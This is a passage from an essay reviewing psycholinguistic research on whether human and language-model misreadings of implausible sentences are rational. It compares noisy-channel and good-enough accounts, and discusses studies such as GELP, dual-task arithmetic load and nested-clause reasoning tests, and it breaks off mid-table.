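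Lieder and Griffiths allow for this in a second version of their formula, which requires a heuristic to be the best one given the information the person has had about the world, rather than the best one for the world as it is. They note that several apparent biases make sense as habits suited to ordinary life, which laboratory tasks do not resemble. A person who misreads an implausible sentence in an experiment may be using a rule that almost never fails elsewhere.

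A rule that was rational in training can therefore cause brittle failures in use. A brittle failure is an error that a system makes by following a cue that no longer indicates the right answer. For example, a model might learn from news reports to treat the dog as the attacker in any sentence about a dog, a person and an injury. If an animal charity then uses the model to sort reports of cruelty, where the person is usually the attacker, the rule will be wrong most of the time, even though it may have been a good one for the news reports.

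Both halves of this verdict need support. Showing that the rule fails now does not show that it was ever worth using. It might have been a poor rule in training as well, if a more accurate one would have needed no more computation. A rational reader would also look for signs that the environment has changed, at least where checking takes little effort. People adjusted to such a change in a short experiment by Gibson and colleagues. When the researchers made implausible sentences more common, participants chose the plausible reading 27.4% of the time instead of 43.9%, though no one had told them how common such sentences would be.

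### Predictions that separate the accounts

Noisy-channel inference and good-enough processing both allow people to choose a plausible reading over a literal one, so both can explain an error such as taking a sentence to mean that the candle was given to the daughter. Passives distinguish the two accounts better. If readers use the good-enough heuristic of treating the first noun as the agent, they should often reverse "The girl was kicked by the ball". On the noisy-channel account, they should rarely reverse it, because that would require two words to have been inserted by mistake. The yes-or-no experiments favour the noisy-channel prediction, since people chose the literal reading 93.4% of the time for sentences that needed two edits. However, Ferreira's listeners made far more errors when they had to name the roles.

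German provides a better comparison, because its articles show who does what and speakers can put the object first. "Der Gärtner hat den Salat gegossen" means "The gardener watered the lettuce", with "der" marking the subject and "den" the object. "Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" also puts the gardener first, but it means "The lettuce watered the gardener". Passives and object-first sentences both put the patient before the agent, so the word-order heuristic should cause misreadings of both.

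Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, found that people made errors mainly on object-first sentences. In their first experiment, 48 people could see each sentence while they answered a yes-or-no question about it. They were right 99.2% of the time on plausible subject-first sentences but about 73% of the time on implausible object-first ones. A second experiment added passives, and people read implausible passives almost as accurately as plausible ones.

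Bader and Meng explain the difference by the error a reader would have to assume. Swapping "den" and "der" turns the sentence about the lettuce into the sensible one about the gardener, and an uncommon structure into a common one. In a collection of German text, Bader and Meng counted 4,462 subject-first active sentences and 652 object-first ones, a ratio of 6.8 to 1. Correcting an object-first sentence therefore produces a structure 6.8 times more common, while correcting a subject-first one produces a structure 6.8 times rarer. All else being equal, the first correction is about 47 times better supported than the second. To repair a passive this way, a reader would have to swap an article with a preposition, a less natural slip, and would end up with a structure about 12 times rarer.

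The simple accounts make different predictions for these sentences:

| Sentence or change | Word-order heuristic | Plausibility heuristic | Noisy-channel inference | Result with yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible active | Few reversals | Many | Few | Few |
| Implausible passive | Many | Many | Few | Few |
| Implausible German object-first sentence | Many | Many | Many | Many |
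| More implausible sentences nearby | No change | No change | Fewer | Fewer |

The last row is less decisive than it looks. Supporters of good-enough processing say that people read more carefully when the task demands it, and a run of strange sentences could have that effect. Ryskin's retyping experiment is harder for them to explain, because extra care would not obviously make people favour one kind of correction over another.

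The noisy-channel account does not explain all misreadings. Bader and Meng say that fast heuristics and the retrieval errors they proposed in 2018 may also contribute. The same person could also use different methods at different times. Paape (2024) tested this in *How do linguistic illusions arise?* with six types of faulty sentence that people often accept, including the candle sentence and "In Maria's class, no test is too difficult to fail". The 356 participants judged whether they understood each sentence and whether it was formally correct.

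Paape reasoned that "slackers", who process the sentence shallowly, will miss the fault and choose "get it, correct". "Inferencers", who notice the fault and work out the intended meaning, will choose "get it, incorrect". "Pedants", who stick to the literal words, may reject the sentence. One person can be all three. Paape fitted a statistical model to people's judgements and response times. In the model, the three processes run at the same time and the fastest determines the answer. The processes traded off against one another within individuals. Attitudes to correct language, willingness to interpret others charitably and style of reasoning all contributed to the differences between people.

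The method assumes that rational inference is conscious, at least when the instructions tell participants to look for errors. Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025), in *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, object that the noisy-channel theory makes no such claim. It describes which answer a reader should reach from the available evidence, whereas good-enough processing describes how the reader gets there. If so, the two aren't competing explanations, because a shallow process could reach roughly the Bayesian answer with little effort.

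The objection is fair, but accepting it makes the theory less informative about individual errors. Someone who chooses "get it, correct" may have repaired the sentence without noticing or may not have read it properly, and the theory no longer distinguishes between the two. They can still produce different patterns across many sentences. If a shortcut approximates noisy-channel inference, its errors should become less common as the repair requires more edits and more common as the source becomes less reliable. If a rule picks the plausible event regardless of the wording, its errors should not depend on the number of edits.

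Zhang and colleagues' own study looked for such a pattern in comparative illusions. "More students have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it compares. The first part refers to a number of students, but "I" refers to one person, so there is no second number to compare. The speaker might have meant that students have been to Russia more often than I have, or that people besides me have been there. In earlier work, the illusion was stronger with a pronoun, as in "than I have", than with a noun, as in "than the teacher has", and nobody had a good explanation.

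The researchers collected acceptability ratings from 494 people. They estimated the probability of each possible intended meaning from language models' word probabilities and separate data on how people interpret the sentences. These estimates tracked the strength of the illusion, including the difference between pronouns and nouns, and helped predict the ratings even after the researchers controlled for the probability of the sentence itself. This is better evidence than showing that a Bayesian explanation is possible, because much of the calculation came from data other than the ratings. But the difference between pronouns and nouns was already known, so a new type of sentence would be a stronger test.

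### Whether any error can be called rational

Critics can reply, with good reason, that some prior, noise model or cost will justify almost any error. For example, Ferreira's 28% error rate on implausible patient-first sentences seems too high for noisy-channel inference. But suppose listeners allow for a different mistake, in which the speaker swapped the two nouns. With the earlier prior of 0.001 and a 0.98 probability of error-free transmission, a swap probability of about 0.00038 gives the plausible reading a probability of 28%. If people choose each reading as often as it is probable, the errors look rational. That swap probability isn't absurd, but its only support is that it reproduces the observed error rate.

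The explanation fails for active sentences. Swapping the nouns also makes "The man bit the dog" plausible, and it leaves the structure unchanged in both cases. The explanation therefore predicts that listeners will reverse the active 28% of the time as well. Ferreira's listeners made errors on only about 4% of agent-first sentences, so a single swap probability cannot explain both results. Noun swaps may be more common in passives, but showing this would require evidence from people's speech errors.

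Bader and Meng's fifth experiment shows how easily an account can accommodate an unexpected result. Thirty-six people answered yes-or-no questions about implausible sentences and then corrected the sentences. Bader and Meng assumed that people use the same noise model for both tasks, so they expected them to correct active sentences mostly by swapping the articles. Instead, participants swapped the nouns in 78% of subject-first sentences and 80% of passives, although their yes-or-no answers suggested that they had hardly considered that the nouns might have been swapped.

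To explain this, Bader and Meng propose that the prior depends on the task. A person answering questions in an experiment may assume that the researchers wrote a strange sentence on purpose, while a person asked to correct the sentence knows that it is wrong. Bader and Meng also suggest that people prefer to keep the original structure. Both ideas are reasonable, and the experiments that varied the number of implausible sentences independently support the effect of the prior. But both ideas came after the fifth experiment's result, so that experiment cannot also count as a test of them.

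Resource rationality leaves similar room for adjustment. In Lieder and Griffiths' procedure, researchers define the task, assume a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, derive the best algorithm, compare it with people's behaviour, and revise the assumptions if the predictions are wrong. This is a sensible way to learn what limits the mind has but a poor test of whether people are rational, because researchers can respond to each failed prediction by changing their estimate of the resources used. Lieder and Griffiths call their approach "a methodological device", not a new standard for judging people. Fitting a resource-rational model to an error therefore isn't enough to show that the error is rational.

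The best reply to the critics is to specify the noise model and the costs before looking at the errors. Bader and Meng's fourth experiment comes close to this. Reviewers had suggested that readers might be correcting single letters instead of swapping whole words, since "den" and "der" differ by only one letter. Bader and Meng therefore replaced "der" with "ein", which is much less like "den". If readers were correcting letters, they should have made fewer errors with "ein". Bader and Meng registered the experiment before collecting data, so they could not choose the explanation afterwards. They found no evidence of a reduction in errors, which favours the swapping of whole words.

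An evaluator who wants to defend a model's misreading can work in the same order. For noisy-channel inference, the evaluator should base the prior on how often the model's users mean something strange, and the noise model on how often they drop, add or swap words. The evaluator could estimate both from a sample of messages whose writers have confirmed what they meant, and should use the same numbers for every sentence, including those the model reads correctly.

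To judge whether a misreading was resource-rational, an evaluator needs to estimate what the extra computation would cost, how much it would improve accuracy, and how much harm a mistake would do. The people who rely on the answer should help estimate the harm, since they would suffer it. If a model misreads 2% of a set of reports, and reasoning at a cost of one cent per report would halve that rate, the reasoning pays for itself whenever a misreading costs more than a dollar. The evaluator should write down the cost of a misreading before counting the errors, because afterward they could always choose a figure low enough to make the shortcut look rational.

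## Do language models misread the way people do?

When a model misreads a sentence, an evaluator can start by testing it on other implausible sentences and comparing its errors with people's. A matching error rate alone doesn't show that the model misreads the way people do, since it may do just as badly on plausible sentences. It may also answer "yes" to most questions, so nearly all its errors would be on questions whose right answer is "no".

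### The GELP dataset

Asami and Sugawara built a dataset called GELP, short for good-enough language processing, to compare people with BERT in this way. Each of its 7,680 items pairs a sentence with a question about who did what, and the answer to half the questions is "yes". For example, one question about "The ball kicked the boy" is whether the ball kicked the boy, and another is whether the boy kicked the ball. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write plausible sentences, corrected them by hand, and swapped the nouns to make an equal number of implausible ones.

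The sentences cover eight constructions: the active, the passive, four that describe giving or making something, as in "The boy gave the apple the girl", and two that use verbs of feeling, as in "The book liked the girl". GELP has three levels of memory load, in which a sentence appears alone, with one extra clause, as in "The girl bought the cup and the ball kicked the boy", or with two.

The 304 English speakers read each sentence, pressed a key that removed it from the screen, and then answered the question. Three people answered each item, and the researchers treated the majority answer as the human answer, which was right for 86.6% of items. A typical participant was probably less accurate, because a majority vote overrides an error made by only one person. If every item were equally hard, people who were each right 77% of the time would produce this result.

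People's accuracy was similar on plausible sentences (87.9%) and implausible ones (85.4%), though Asami and Sugawara had expected more errors on the implausible ones. Accuracy differed much more by the correct answer to the question, at 96.7% when it was "yes" and 76.5% when it was "no". Extra clauses lowered accuracy on the "no" items from 86.9% to 67.3%, while accuracy on the "yes" items stayed above 94%. Asami and Sugawara suggest that people had stored the words without working out the structure in detail, and so tended to say "yes" when a question repeated the words of the sentence.

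A model could therefore match people on GELP without relying on plausibility. Accepting a question because its words look familiar is also a shortcut, and perhaps a good-enough one, but it does not depend on the knowledge that boys kick balls. People show almost no plausibility effect on GELP, so there is little for a model to reproduce. This does not refute the studies that found an effect, because about half of GELP's sentences are implausible, and noisy-channel inference predicts that people read more literally when strange sentences are common.

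Asami and Sugawara tested 24 versions of BERT on the same items. These had 2 to 12 layers, the successive stages of processing, and 2 to 12 attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different words. Each model received a statement in place of the question and had to decide whether it followed from the sentence. All 24 first had extra training on sentence pairs, some of which taught them not to accept a statement just because it repeated the sentence's words. Without those pairs, BERT-base, the largest of the 24, was right only 53% of the time.

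Asami and Sugawara scored each model by how often it gave the same answer as people, whether or not the answer was right. BERT-base matched people on 74.3% of items, and six smaller versions matched them on 70% to 73%. They conclude that a model does not need many layers to process language in a good-enough way.

The matching score is a poor measure of human-like error, however. A model that made no mistakes would match people on 86.6% of items, since that is how often people were right. A model that always said "yes" would match them on about 60%. BERT-base's score lies between the two, so it could have scored higher by making fewer mistakes of any kind. The accuracy figures are more informative:

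| Items | People | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 86.6% | 69.2% |
| Sentence alone | 92.8% | 74.1% |
| One extra clause | 86.2% | 68.3% |
| Two extra clauses | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Passives with the answer "no" | 85.6% | 43.5% |
| Giving and making with the answer "no" | 66.0% | 7.0% |

People and language models both did worse when sentences had extra clauses, and both found sentences about giving and making hard. But after reading that the boy gave the apple the girl, BERT-base almost always accepted that he gave the girl the apple. People made that kind of error about a third of the time.

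In the published figures, BERT-base was wrong on 30.8% of items, people were wrong on 13.4%, and the two disagreed on 25.7%. Both were therefore wrong on (30.8 + 13.4 − 25.7) ÷ 2, or about 9%, of the items. If their errors were unrelated, the overlap would be about 4%. But the expected overlap rises to almost 9% if both simply did worse on the "no" items and on certain constructions. This leaves little sign that BERT-base and people had trouble with the same individual sentences.

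When Asami and Sugawara retrained BERT-base with 800 extra examples of passives and of sentences about giving and making, its matching score rose to 84.3%. This suggests that many of the original errors came from gaps in the training data, but the improvement may not extend to other sentences because the new examples closely resembled the test items. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reuses GELP to study how a second task affects a model.

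### Early tests of chatbots and illusions

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran 12 psycholinguistic experiments on ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open chatbot, presenting each item 1,000 times. One experiment used the candle sentences from Gibson and colleagues' work on noisy-channel inference. The 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT interpreted 92% of sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter" non-literally, where a speaker might have dropped a "to". It did the same for 56% of sentences like "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where the speaker would have had to add one.

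People in Gibson and colleagues' experiments showed a difference in the same direction, giving non-literal readings 54% and 34% of the time, though those figures also cover other constructions. ChatGPT gave non-literal readings far more often than people did. Vicuna gave them 54% and 47% of the time, a difference that was not reliable.

A preference for "yes" may explain some of ChatGPT's high rate, since "yes" is the non-literal answer in Cai and colleagues' example. But a general preference for "yes" would affect both constructions equally, so it can't easily explain the 36-point gap between them.

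Another experiment, similar to the Moses question, asked ChatGPT to answer trivia questions or say "wrong" if it detected an error, such as a description of Snoopy as a cat. It reported only 13% of these errors, and 17% when the wrong word was less closely related, such as "mouse". People also notice the less closely related words more readily. Cai and colleagues counted ChatGPT as human-like in 10 of the 12 experiments and Vicuna in 7, but they were counting effects in the same direction as the human ones, and many differed greatly in size.

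*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) examines word probabilities in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 for language illusions, which are sentences that people accept although something is wrong with them. One example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which most people take to mean that every head injury needs attention, the opposite of its literal meaning. In another type, such as "The hunter who no villager trusted will ever shoot a bear", "ever" needs a negative word such as "no", but the "no" is in the wrong part of the sentence. A model susceptible to an illusion should assign it a higher probability than a similar sentence that people reject.

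The results depended on the measure. All four models showed the "ever" illusion in the surprisal of that word, but none did in perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal of the whole sentence. For the head-injury sentences, only RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed the illusion, and only in the surprisal of the last word. No model consistently resembled people, but the models didn't read such sentences literally and correctly either, because they preferred the wrong sentence in some closely related pairs.

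### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *When Men Bite Dogs*, Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz (2025) adapted Ferreira's sentences into Turkish. Twenty-six students read them word by word and judged whether each event was plausible. They correctly judged 96% of ordinary actives and 99% of ordinary passives, but when the roles were unusual, as in "The men bit the dog", accuracy fell to 71% for actives and 80% for passives. When swapping the roles made the event impossible, as with an apron wearing a chef, accuracy was 99%.

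The researchers counted students as misreading "The men bit the dog" if they called it plausible. But a student could understand the sentence and still think that men sometimes bite dogs. The error rates of 29% and 20% are therefore best treated as upper limits on misreading.

Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz compared the students with two Turkish versions of GPT-2 and a Turkish version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Surprisal from the larger GPT-2 model helped predict how long people spent on the verb, but surprisal from Llama did not. They also measured how much weight the models' attention heads gave each noun when processing the Turkish word for "by". Swapping the roles often shifted attention towards the wrong noun in the GPT-2 models, while Llama's attention stayed fairly steady. They conclude that GPT-2 relied on plausibility more than people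 do and Llama less. However, they did not ask the models who did what, and attention to a noun does not show that a model treats it as the agent.

Cong and Rayz (2025), in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, studied the comparative illusion, whose examples linguists also call Escher sentences. "More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did" is an ordinary comparison. Changing "Americans" to "the Americans" produces a strong illusion, and changing it to "the American" produces a weak one, which people find less acceptable. GPT-4o-mini, rating the sentences from 1 to 7, put them in the same order as people:

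| Sentence ends with | People (approximate) | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| than Americans did | 6.5 | 5.55 |
| than the Americans did | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| than the American did | 4.5 | 5.10 |

People's ratings fell by a full point at each step. GPT-4o-mini's fell by 0.05 at the first step, from the ordinary comparison to the strong illusion. That drop is far too small to be evidence that it distinguished the two.

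Cong and Rayz also asked 24 people and GPT-4o-mini who made fewer sandwiches. The people and the model usually chose the phrase just before "did", whichever version they had read. The researchers interpret this as shallow processing, but someone who carefully worked out what the speaker probably meant could give the same answer. They also measured surprisal at "did" in seven other models. It was lowest for the strong illusion, lower even than for the ordinary comparison, which differs from the human order. The evidence for good-enough processing therefore comes mainly from one small model's answers to prompts.

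In all these tests, relying on plausibility leads to a wrong answer or to accepting a faulty sentence. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) instead uses sentences whose grammar allows two readings, so plausibility is the best guide available. One Turkish sentence can mean that a fashion model ran away from reporters or that her bodyguard did. The fashion model is more likely to run. Eighty-six people read sentences like this and chose between the two nouns. They chose the second noun, here the bodyguard, 26.3% of the time when plausibility favoured the first and 65.2% when it favoured the second, a difference of 38.9 percentage points.

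Karakaş tested three language models by comparing the probabilities of two continuations, each of which fitted only one reading. A Turkish GPT-2's preference did not shift. A small Turkish reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 shifted by 10 points in the right direction, and Qwen3-30B shifted by 20 points in the wrong one. Neither shift was statistically reliable, and Qwen3 was tested on only 20 sentences, 10 of each kind, so its 20-point shift amounts to two sentences. A finer measure, based on how strongly Qwen3 preferred one continuation, did show a reliable shift in the wrong direction. The study gives good evidence that people use plausibility here, but weaker evidence that these models do not, and it excluded the strongest models for Turkish.

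Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) came closer to giving people and models the same task. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, they asked people and 31 models the same comprehension questions about seven difficult English sentence structures. Four were types of garden-path sentence, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" The other three strained memory or logic. Each person answered one question about one sentence.

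People were right on 25.8% of garden-path sentences, which require a reader to abandon a first interpretation, and 32.4% of the others. GPT-5, at its low reasoning setting, was right on 46.8% of garden-path sentences and 93.7% of the others. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that models handle the other structures well because they have more working memory than people, but say this still needs testing. The order of difficulty was closer to the human order in models with more parameters, and for o4-mini the correlation with the human order was 0.93, though this is based on only seven structures.

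People in this study were right only 36.9% of the time on sentences such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. They saw each word for less than half a second, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer. The researchers counted late answers as wrong, so some of the human errors may be late answers. The models were given the whole sentence at once, so GPT-5's lead over people is partly due to the difference in conditions.

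Wrong first readings can also affect what a model writes next. In a 2006 experiment by Roger van Gompel and colleagues, people completed fragments such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object, such as "the baby", 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after a version in which a comma prevented the misreading, apparently because the abandoned reading still influenced them. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested for the same effect in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. After a garden-path sentence, the models became more likely to treat the next noun as an object. This effect was about three quarters as large as the effect of a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

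Ding found this only by adding controls that the human experiment did not need. A garden-path sentence without its comma also makes a model more likely to leave out commas, and so to write garden-path sentences of its own. As a result, the simple comparison that shows the effect in people gives the opposite result in models, and copying the human experiment would have led to the wrong conclusion. Ding therefore added versions with verbs that cannot take an object, such as "slept", to separate the effect of the abandoned reading from the effect of the missing comma.

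GPT-5 is the newest model in any of these studies. The strongest public models of late 2026 may well behave differently, especially when they reason before answering.

### Why the studies disagree

In most of these studies, people and models did different things:

| Study | What people did | What the models were scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Asami and Sugawara | Answered questions from memory | Judging whether a statement follows from a sentence |
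| Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz | Judged plausibility | Word probabilities and attention |
| Cong and Rayz | Rated sentences and answered questions | The same tasks for one model, word probabilities for others |
| Karakaş | Chose between two nouns | Probabilities of two continuations |
| Amouyal and colleagues | Answered questions from memory | The same questions, with the sentence in view |

Whether researchers prompt a model or measure its probabilities matters most. Cong and Rayz found a human-like order with prompts and a different one with surprisal. But they prompted GPT-4o-mini and measured surprisal in other models, so the difference could come from the models as well as the method. Hu and Levy's earlier comparison is better evidence that the method matters, because they applied both methods to each model.

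The probability a model gives to a sentence's own words may also be weak evidence of how the model interprets the sentence. "The dog was bitten by the man" describes a strange event, so a model that gets the roles right should give "man" a fairly low probability, but that probability does not show which noun the model would name as the biter. A more informative test compares continuations that fit only one reading, such as "The one who did the biting was the man" and the same sentence ending in "dog". The method Cutter and colleagues used with readers would also work. An evaluator could check whether "The king rode back to his castle" becomes less probable after a sentence in which a peasant executes the king.

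The right method depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Prompting a working assistant as its users do makes sense for judging its errors, since users act on its answers. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to different continuations is better for finding out whether it has learned the relevant grammar, if the provider supplies them. Comparisons with people should pair the model's answers with people's answers, and its surprisal with their reading times.

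Prompting introduces a bias towards answering "yes". In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported this bias in three language models, and GELP's participants seem to have had it too. In the examples that Amouyal and colleagues give, the right answer to every garden-path question is "no", so a model that favoured "yes" would appear to make human-like mistakes. As a safeguard, their study also asks the same questions after easy versions of the sentences. A model that always answers "yes" will do badly on both versions, as some of the weakest models did.

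Another remedy is to ask about both readings. Suppose that after "The dog was bitten by the man", and many sentences like it, a model says "yes" to 95% of questions like "Did the man bite the dog?" and to 40% of questions like "Did the dog bite the man?" Asking only the first kind of question gives an error rate of 5%, and asking only the second gives 40%. Asking both equally often gives 22.5% and reveals the bias. Some tasks avoid the problem. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), an earlier paper by Amouyal and colleagues, the image generator DALL-E 3 received a garden-path sentence about a boy washing and a dog. It drew the boy washing the dog, although the sentence meant that the boy washed himself.

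Model size also affects the results, but not always in the same direction. According to Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, models that predicted words more accurately used to match human reading times better. This reversed around 2022, because newer models predict words much better than people can. A typical English-speaking child has heard at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also memorize far more of their training text than people do of what they read. A large model can predict that "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" continues with "Tupelo", which most readers cannot guess.

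Oh and Linzen's second explanation is that a model keeps every earlier word available, while people forget. This may be why models show only mild difficulty when a garden-path sentence reveals its structure. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) also found that surprisal from the models it tested could not account for people's difficulty at that point. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their explanations as preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts that did not vary memory in a controlled way.

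Reading times reflect how hard each word is to predict, whereas comprehension questions test the final interpretation. This difference helps explain why Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz found that GPT-2 matched reading times better than Llama, while Amouyal and colleagues found that larger models were more human-like. A large model can predict the next word much better than people do and still answer that the man hunted the deer.

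### From human-like errors to rational ones

Researchers have not settled how far people's misreadings are rational, so even a perfect match between a model's errors and people's would not show that the model's errors were rational.

The justification for people's errors may also not apply to the model. Both people and BERT-base became less accurate on GELP as the sentences grew longer. People had to hold the sentence in memory, so accepting a few more errors might have been a sensible way to save effort. BERT-base had access to the whole text throughout, and making errors did not reduce its computation.

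Models can acquire human-like errors by learning from human writing, without balancing accuracy against effort. The resemblance would then reflect the training text and would not be evidence of such a trade-off.

ChatGPT departed from the literal reading of the candle sentences much more often when a single dropped word would explain the sentence, as noisy-channel inference predicts. If it had simply chosen the plausible event, it should have treated both sentences alike. This is some evidence that the model had learned which mistakes writers tend to make. It does not show that 92% was the right rate, which depends on how often ChatGPT's users mean such sentences literally.

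A model can also differ from people without being irrational. GPT-5 answered every question correctly about sentences like the one with the banker and the barber, where people did worse than guessing. If that accuracy takes no extra processing, there is no reason to prefer the human errors. In Karakaş's ambiguous sentences, by contrast, people did well to use plausibility. A model that ignored it there would be discarding useful evidence, so its difference from people would be a fault.

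Comparing models with people is still useful because it can show that a model has trouble with a whole construction rather than with plausibility. It may also show how much a human reviewer will help, since a reviewer who tends to misread the same sentences as the model is more likely to miss its mistakes.

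## Does the shortcut give way when more effort is available?

If a system takes a shortcut to save effort, it should do so less often when more effort is readily available or a mistake would have serious consequences, and more often when it needs the same resources for other work. Researchers can test this by changing how much effort a model can use and checking whether it misreads implausible sentences more or less often. But they first need to know what the model could be saving, because a language model does not get tired or fall behind in a conversation.

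### What a model could save

A model that answers immediately saves almost no computation by relying on plausibility, since every token passes through the same layers. But careful reading could use more of the model's depth and capacity, more reasoning tokens, or more computation during training.

The number of layers limits how many sequential operations a model can carry out before it produces a token. Working out who did what in a sentence with six nested clauses may take more operations than the layers allow. Plausibility may then be the best guide the model has left, but relying on it saves no computation because the model has already run out. A simpler rule may also free some of the network's capacity.

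Every token a model generates while reasoning adds to the cost of its answer. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of runs with reasoning switched on. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports costs for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 problems about when to stop. A thousand decisions cost 31 cents in fast mode, 55 cents with low effort and 75 cents with high effort. Low effort clearly improved the decisions, but high effort brought no detectable gain over medium. Using fast mode instead of low effort would save 24 cents per thousand decisions, which matters only at very large volumes.

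Models also have to repeat this effort each time because reasoning doesn't change their weights, whereas a person who often does the same sum gets quicker at it. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), reasoning allowed models to count letters reliably, but it took more tokens as the number of letters grew.

Developers can train those weights to produce shorter responses. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 penalised length, those of Kimi K3 penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, and those of Inkling applied a penalty for each token. A model trained this way could learn to skip reasoning that rarely helps. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), however, points out that if training happens to favour long responses, a model may keep generating after the expected gain in accuracy has become small.

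### Reading while doing sums

In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Rei Emura and Saku Sugawara tried to put a model under load by inserting pieces of arithmetic between the words of the longest sentences from GELP, the dataset of plausible and implausible sentences. One item begins "The 5 cocktail + blended 6 the = bartender x5633". This mixes the clause "The cocktail blended the bartender" with the sum 5 + 6, and "x5633" is a label for the answer to the sum.

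Each model answered yes-or-no questions under three conditions. In the single task, the prompt contained the sentence without arithmetic. In the noisy single task, the prompt also contained arithmetic that the model was told to ignore. In the dual task, the model had to solve the sums, write down the results and then answer the question. The sums ranged from two one-digit numbers to three 30-digit numbers.

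The measure is a difference in differences. For each condition, Emura and Sugawara calculated a plausibility gap:

plausibility gap = accuracy on plausible sentences − accuracy on implausible sentences

They then subtracted the gap in the single or noisy task from the gap in the dual task. If load made a model equally worse at everything, both accuracies would fall by the same amount and the gap would not change. The comparison with the noisy task matters more because the text is equally jumbled in the noisy and dual tasks.

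All seven models tested could do the single task and easy sums reasonably well. The analysis excluded constructions that a model handled badly in the single task, and trials where it got a sum wrong. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini shifted towards plausibility in the dual task. GPT-4o was less accurate on implausible sentences in the dual task than in the other conditions for four of its six remaining constructions. The reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed a similar pattern but stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout, so their shift was statistically reliable but small. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did about as badly in the noisy task as in the dual task, so the jumbled text is enough to explain their errors.

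Emura and Sugawara also gave people the task, with one-digit sums only. Fourteen of the 33 recruits passed the screening:

| Condition | Plausible | Implausible | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 95% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Noisy single | 88% | 84% | 3.5 |
| Dual | 82% | 75% | 6.4 |

The gap grew under load, as expected, but the researchers ran no significance test because the sample was so small. A rough calculation suggests this was the right decision. Each person did 65 trials, so even if every trial had counted, each of the six averages would be based on about 150 answers. If those answers are treated as independent, the standard error of the change in the gap from the noisy to the dual task is about 6 points, twice the 2.9-point change. People's accuracy on plausible sentences also fell by 13 points between the single and dual tasks, so most of the effect of load was unrelated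 to plausibility.

The result for GPT-4o is firmer, but the sums may not have used up a scarce resource. GPT-4o wrote them out before it answered the question, and each token it wrote had its own pass through the network. The dual prompt also instructed models to prioritize the quality of the arithmetic over the question about the sentence. GPT-4o may have read the sentence less carefully because of that instruction, or because the written sums came between the sentence and the answer. A better control would keep the same instruction about priorities but have the model copy out finished sums instead of solving them.

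### Rational inference or dropped words

Emura and Sugawara call the shift "rational inference", the term noisy-channel researchers use for working out what a speaker probably meant. They say they are describing behaviour without taking a side on its cause. The label still implies a cause, and GPT-4o's errors do not fit it well.

Under load, GPT-4o often misread passives such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail". The noisy-channel account predicts few such reversals, because each requires assuming that two words, here "was" and "by", were added by mistake. Ignoring those words leaves "bartender blend cocktail", and the word-order heuristic then makes the bartender the agent. Emura and Sugawara suggest that the models relied on the order of the content words and neglected the function words.

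All three models that shifted made many errors on sentences like "The chef sent the friend to the gift", but both accounts predict these errors, so we can't use them to distinguish between the two. A model that ignores "to" would read the sentence as "The chef sent the friend the gift", and so would a model that infers the speaker added a single "to" by mistake.

The comparison between conditions also makes the label harder to justify. A reader who sees digits and symbols scattered through a sentence might well treat the text as unreliable and give more weight to plausibility. If so, the gap should be larger in both the noisy and dual tasks, because they contain the same digits and symbols. This explanation fits the four models that did badly in both conditions better than it fits GPT-4o.

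The best defence of the label is that load damages the reader's memory of the sentence. A person busy with sums may forget whether the sentence contained "by", and it is then reasonable to rely on plausibility. GPT-4o still had the "by" in its prompt, so a defender would have to show that the sums made the word harder for the model to use.

Some of the errors came from a preference for "yes". The three models that shifted made more errors when the right answer was "no". This preference can't explain all the errors, because the models' plausibility gap also grew on questions where the right answer was "yes".

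### Reasoning about implausible sentences

The opposite test lets the model reason at greater length. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Each further level adds a clause, up to six. The implausible versions swap the nouns' verbs, so that a mailman seats a waiter and the waiter delivers mail.

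Easy questions asked what someone did or who did it. Half of the medium questions asked for the number of entities in the sentence, and the other half asked things like "What did the entity that was startled do?" The gaps below, in percentage points, come from the accuracies for sentences with six nested clauses:

| Model | Easy, no reasoning | Easy, reasoning | Medium, no reasoning | Medium, reasoning |
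|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.9 | 2.7 | −1.7 | 13.1 |
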